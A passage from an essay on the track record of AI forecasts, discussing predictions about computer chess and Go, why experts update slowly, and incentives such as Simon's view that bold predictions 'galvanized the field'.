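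Schaeffer had changed his mind considerably, but not enough. He based his estimate of the pace of progress on chess, and he was judging the version of AlphaGo in DeepMind's paper, although the company was still improving the program. The day before the match, Brundage extrapolated from DeepMind's figures on how much stronger AlphaGo became with more hardware, and thought it had a very good chance of winning. In 2011 Yamashita had also forecast well by extending a trend in Go itself. Two cases don't prove a rule, but they suggest that past rates of progress are least reliable for forecasting when they come from a different problem.

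Slow updating may also come from a lack of practice. Armstrong and colleagues cite research that found experts do well on repetitive tasks with quick feedback and badly on unique tasks with late or no feedback. A chess player learns within hours whether a move was good, but someone who forecasts human-level AI for 2045 will get very little feedback before retiring. Armstrong's team recommends breaking the problem into parts and asking experts to design a simple model instead of relying on their overall impression.

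Forecasters can also gain from promising too much. Berliner recalled that whenever he discussed the chess forecast with Simon in later years, Simon said such predictions were important because they "galvanized the field" toward certain goals. This is only a recollection, but it is unusually direct evidence of a motive other than accuracy. Being wrong doesn't seem to have bothered Simon much. In an email exchange about the source of the forecast, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called the set of four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" that he would repeat. Gobet reports that Simon regarded thirty years instead of ten as a rather small error. Measured from his speech, the chess milestone took forty years, four times as long as he forecast. If the 27 years that Kurzweil allowed in 2002 were off by the same factor, a computer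 would pass the Turing test in 2110.

Commercial motives may have influenced some forecasts, but this is hard to prove. Google was lobbying for rules on self-driving cars when Brin gave his forecast, and Musk was selling the cars he made promises about, though both may have believed what they said.

Forecasters can also benefit from caution, at least after a disappointment. The advice Mitchell received in 1990 shows that a connection with AI could hurt a young researcher's career, so such researchers had reason not to promise much. Coulom told Wired that he didn't like to make predictions. But neither case shows that anyone gave a later date than they believed, so the effect of this incentive on forecasts is conjecture.

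Armstrong and colleagues found no sign in the 95 dated predictions of the "Maes-Garreau law", the supposed tendency of people to predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from death.
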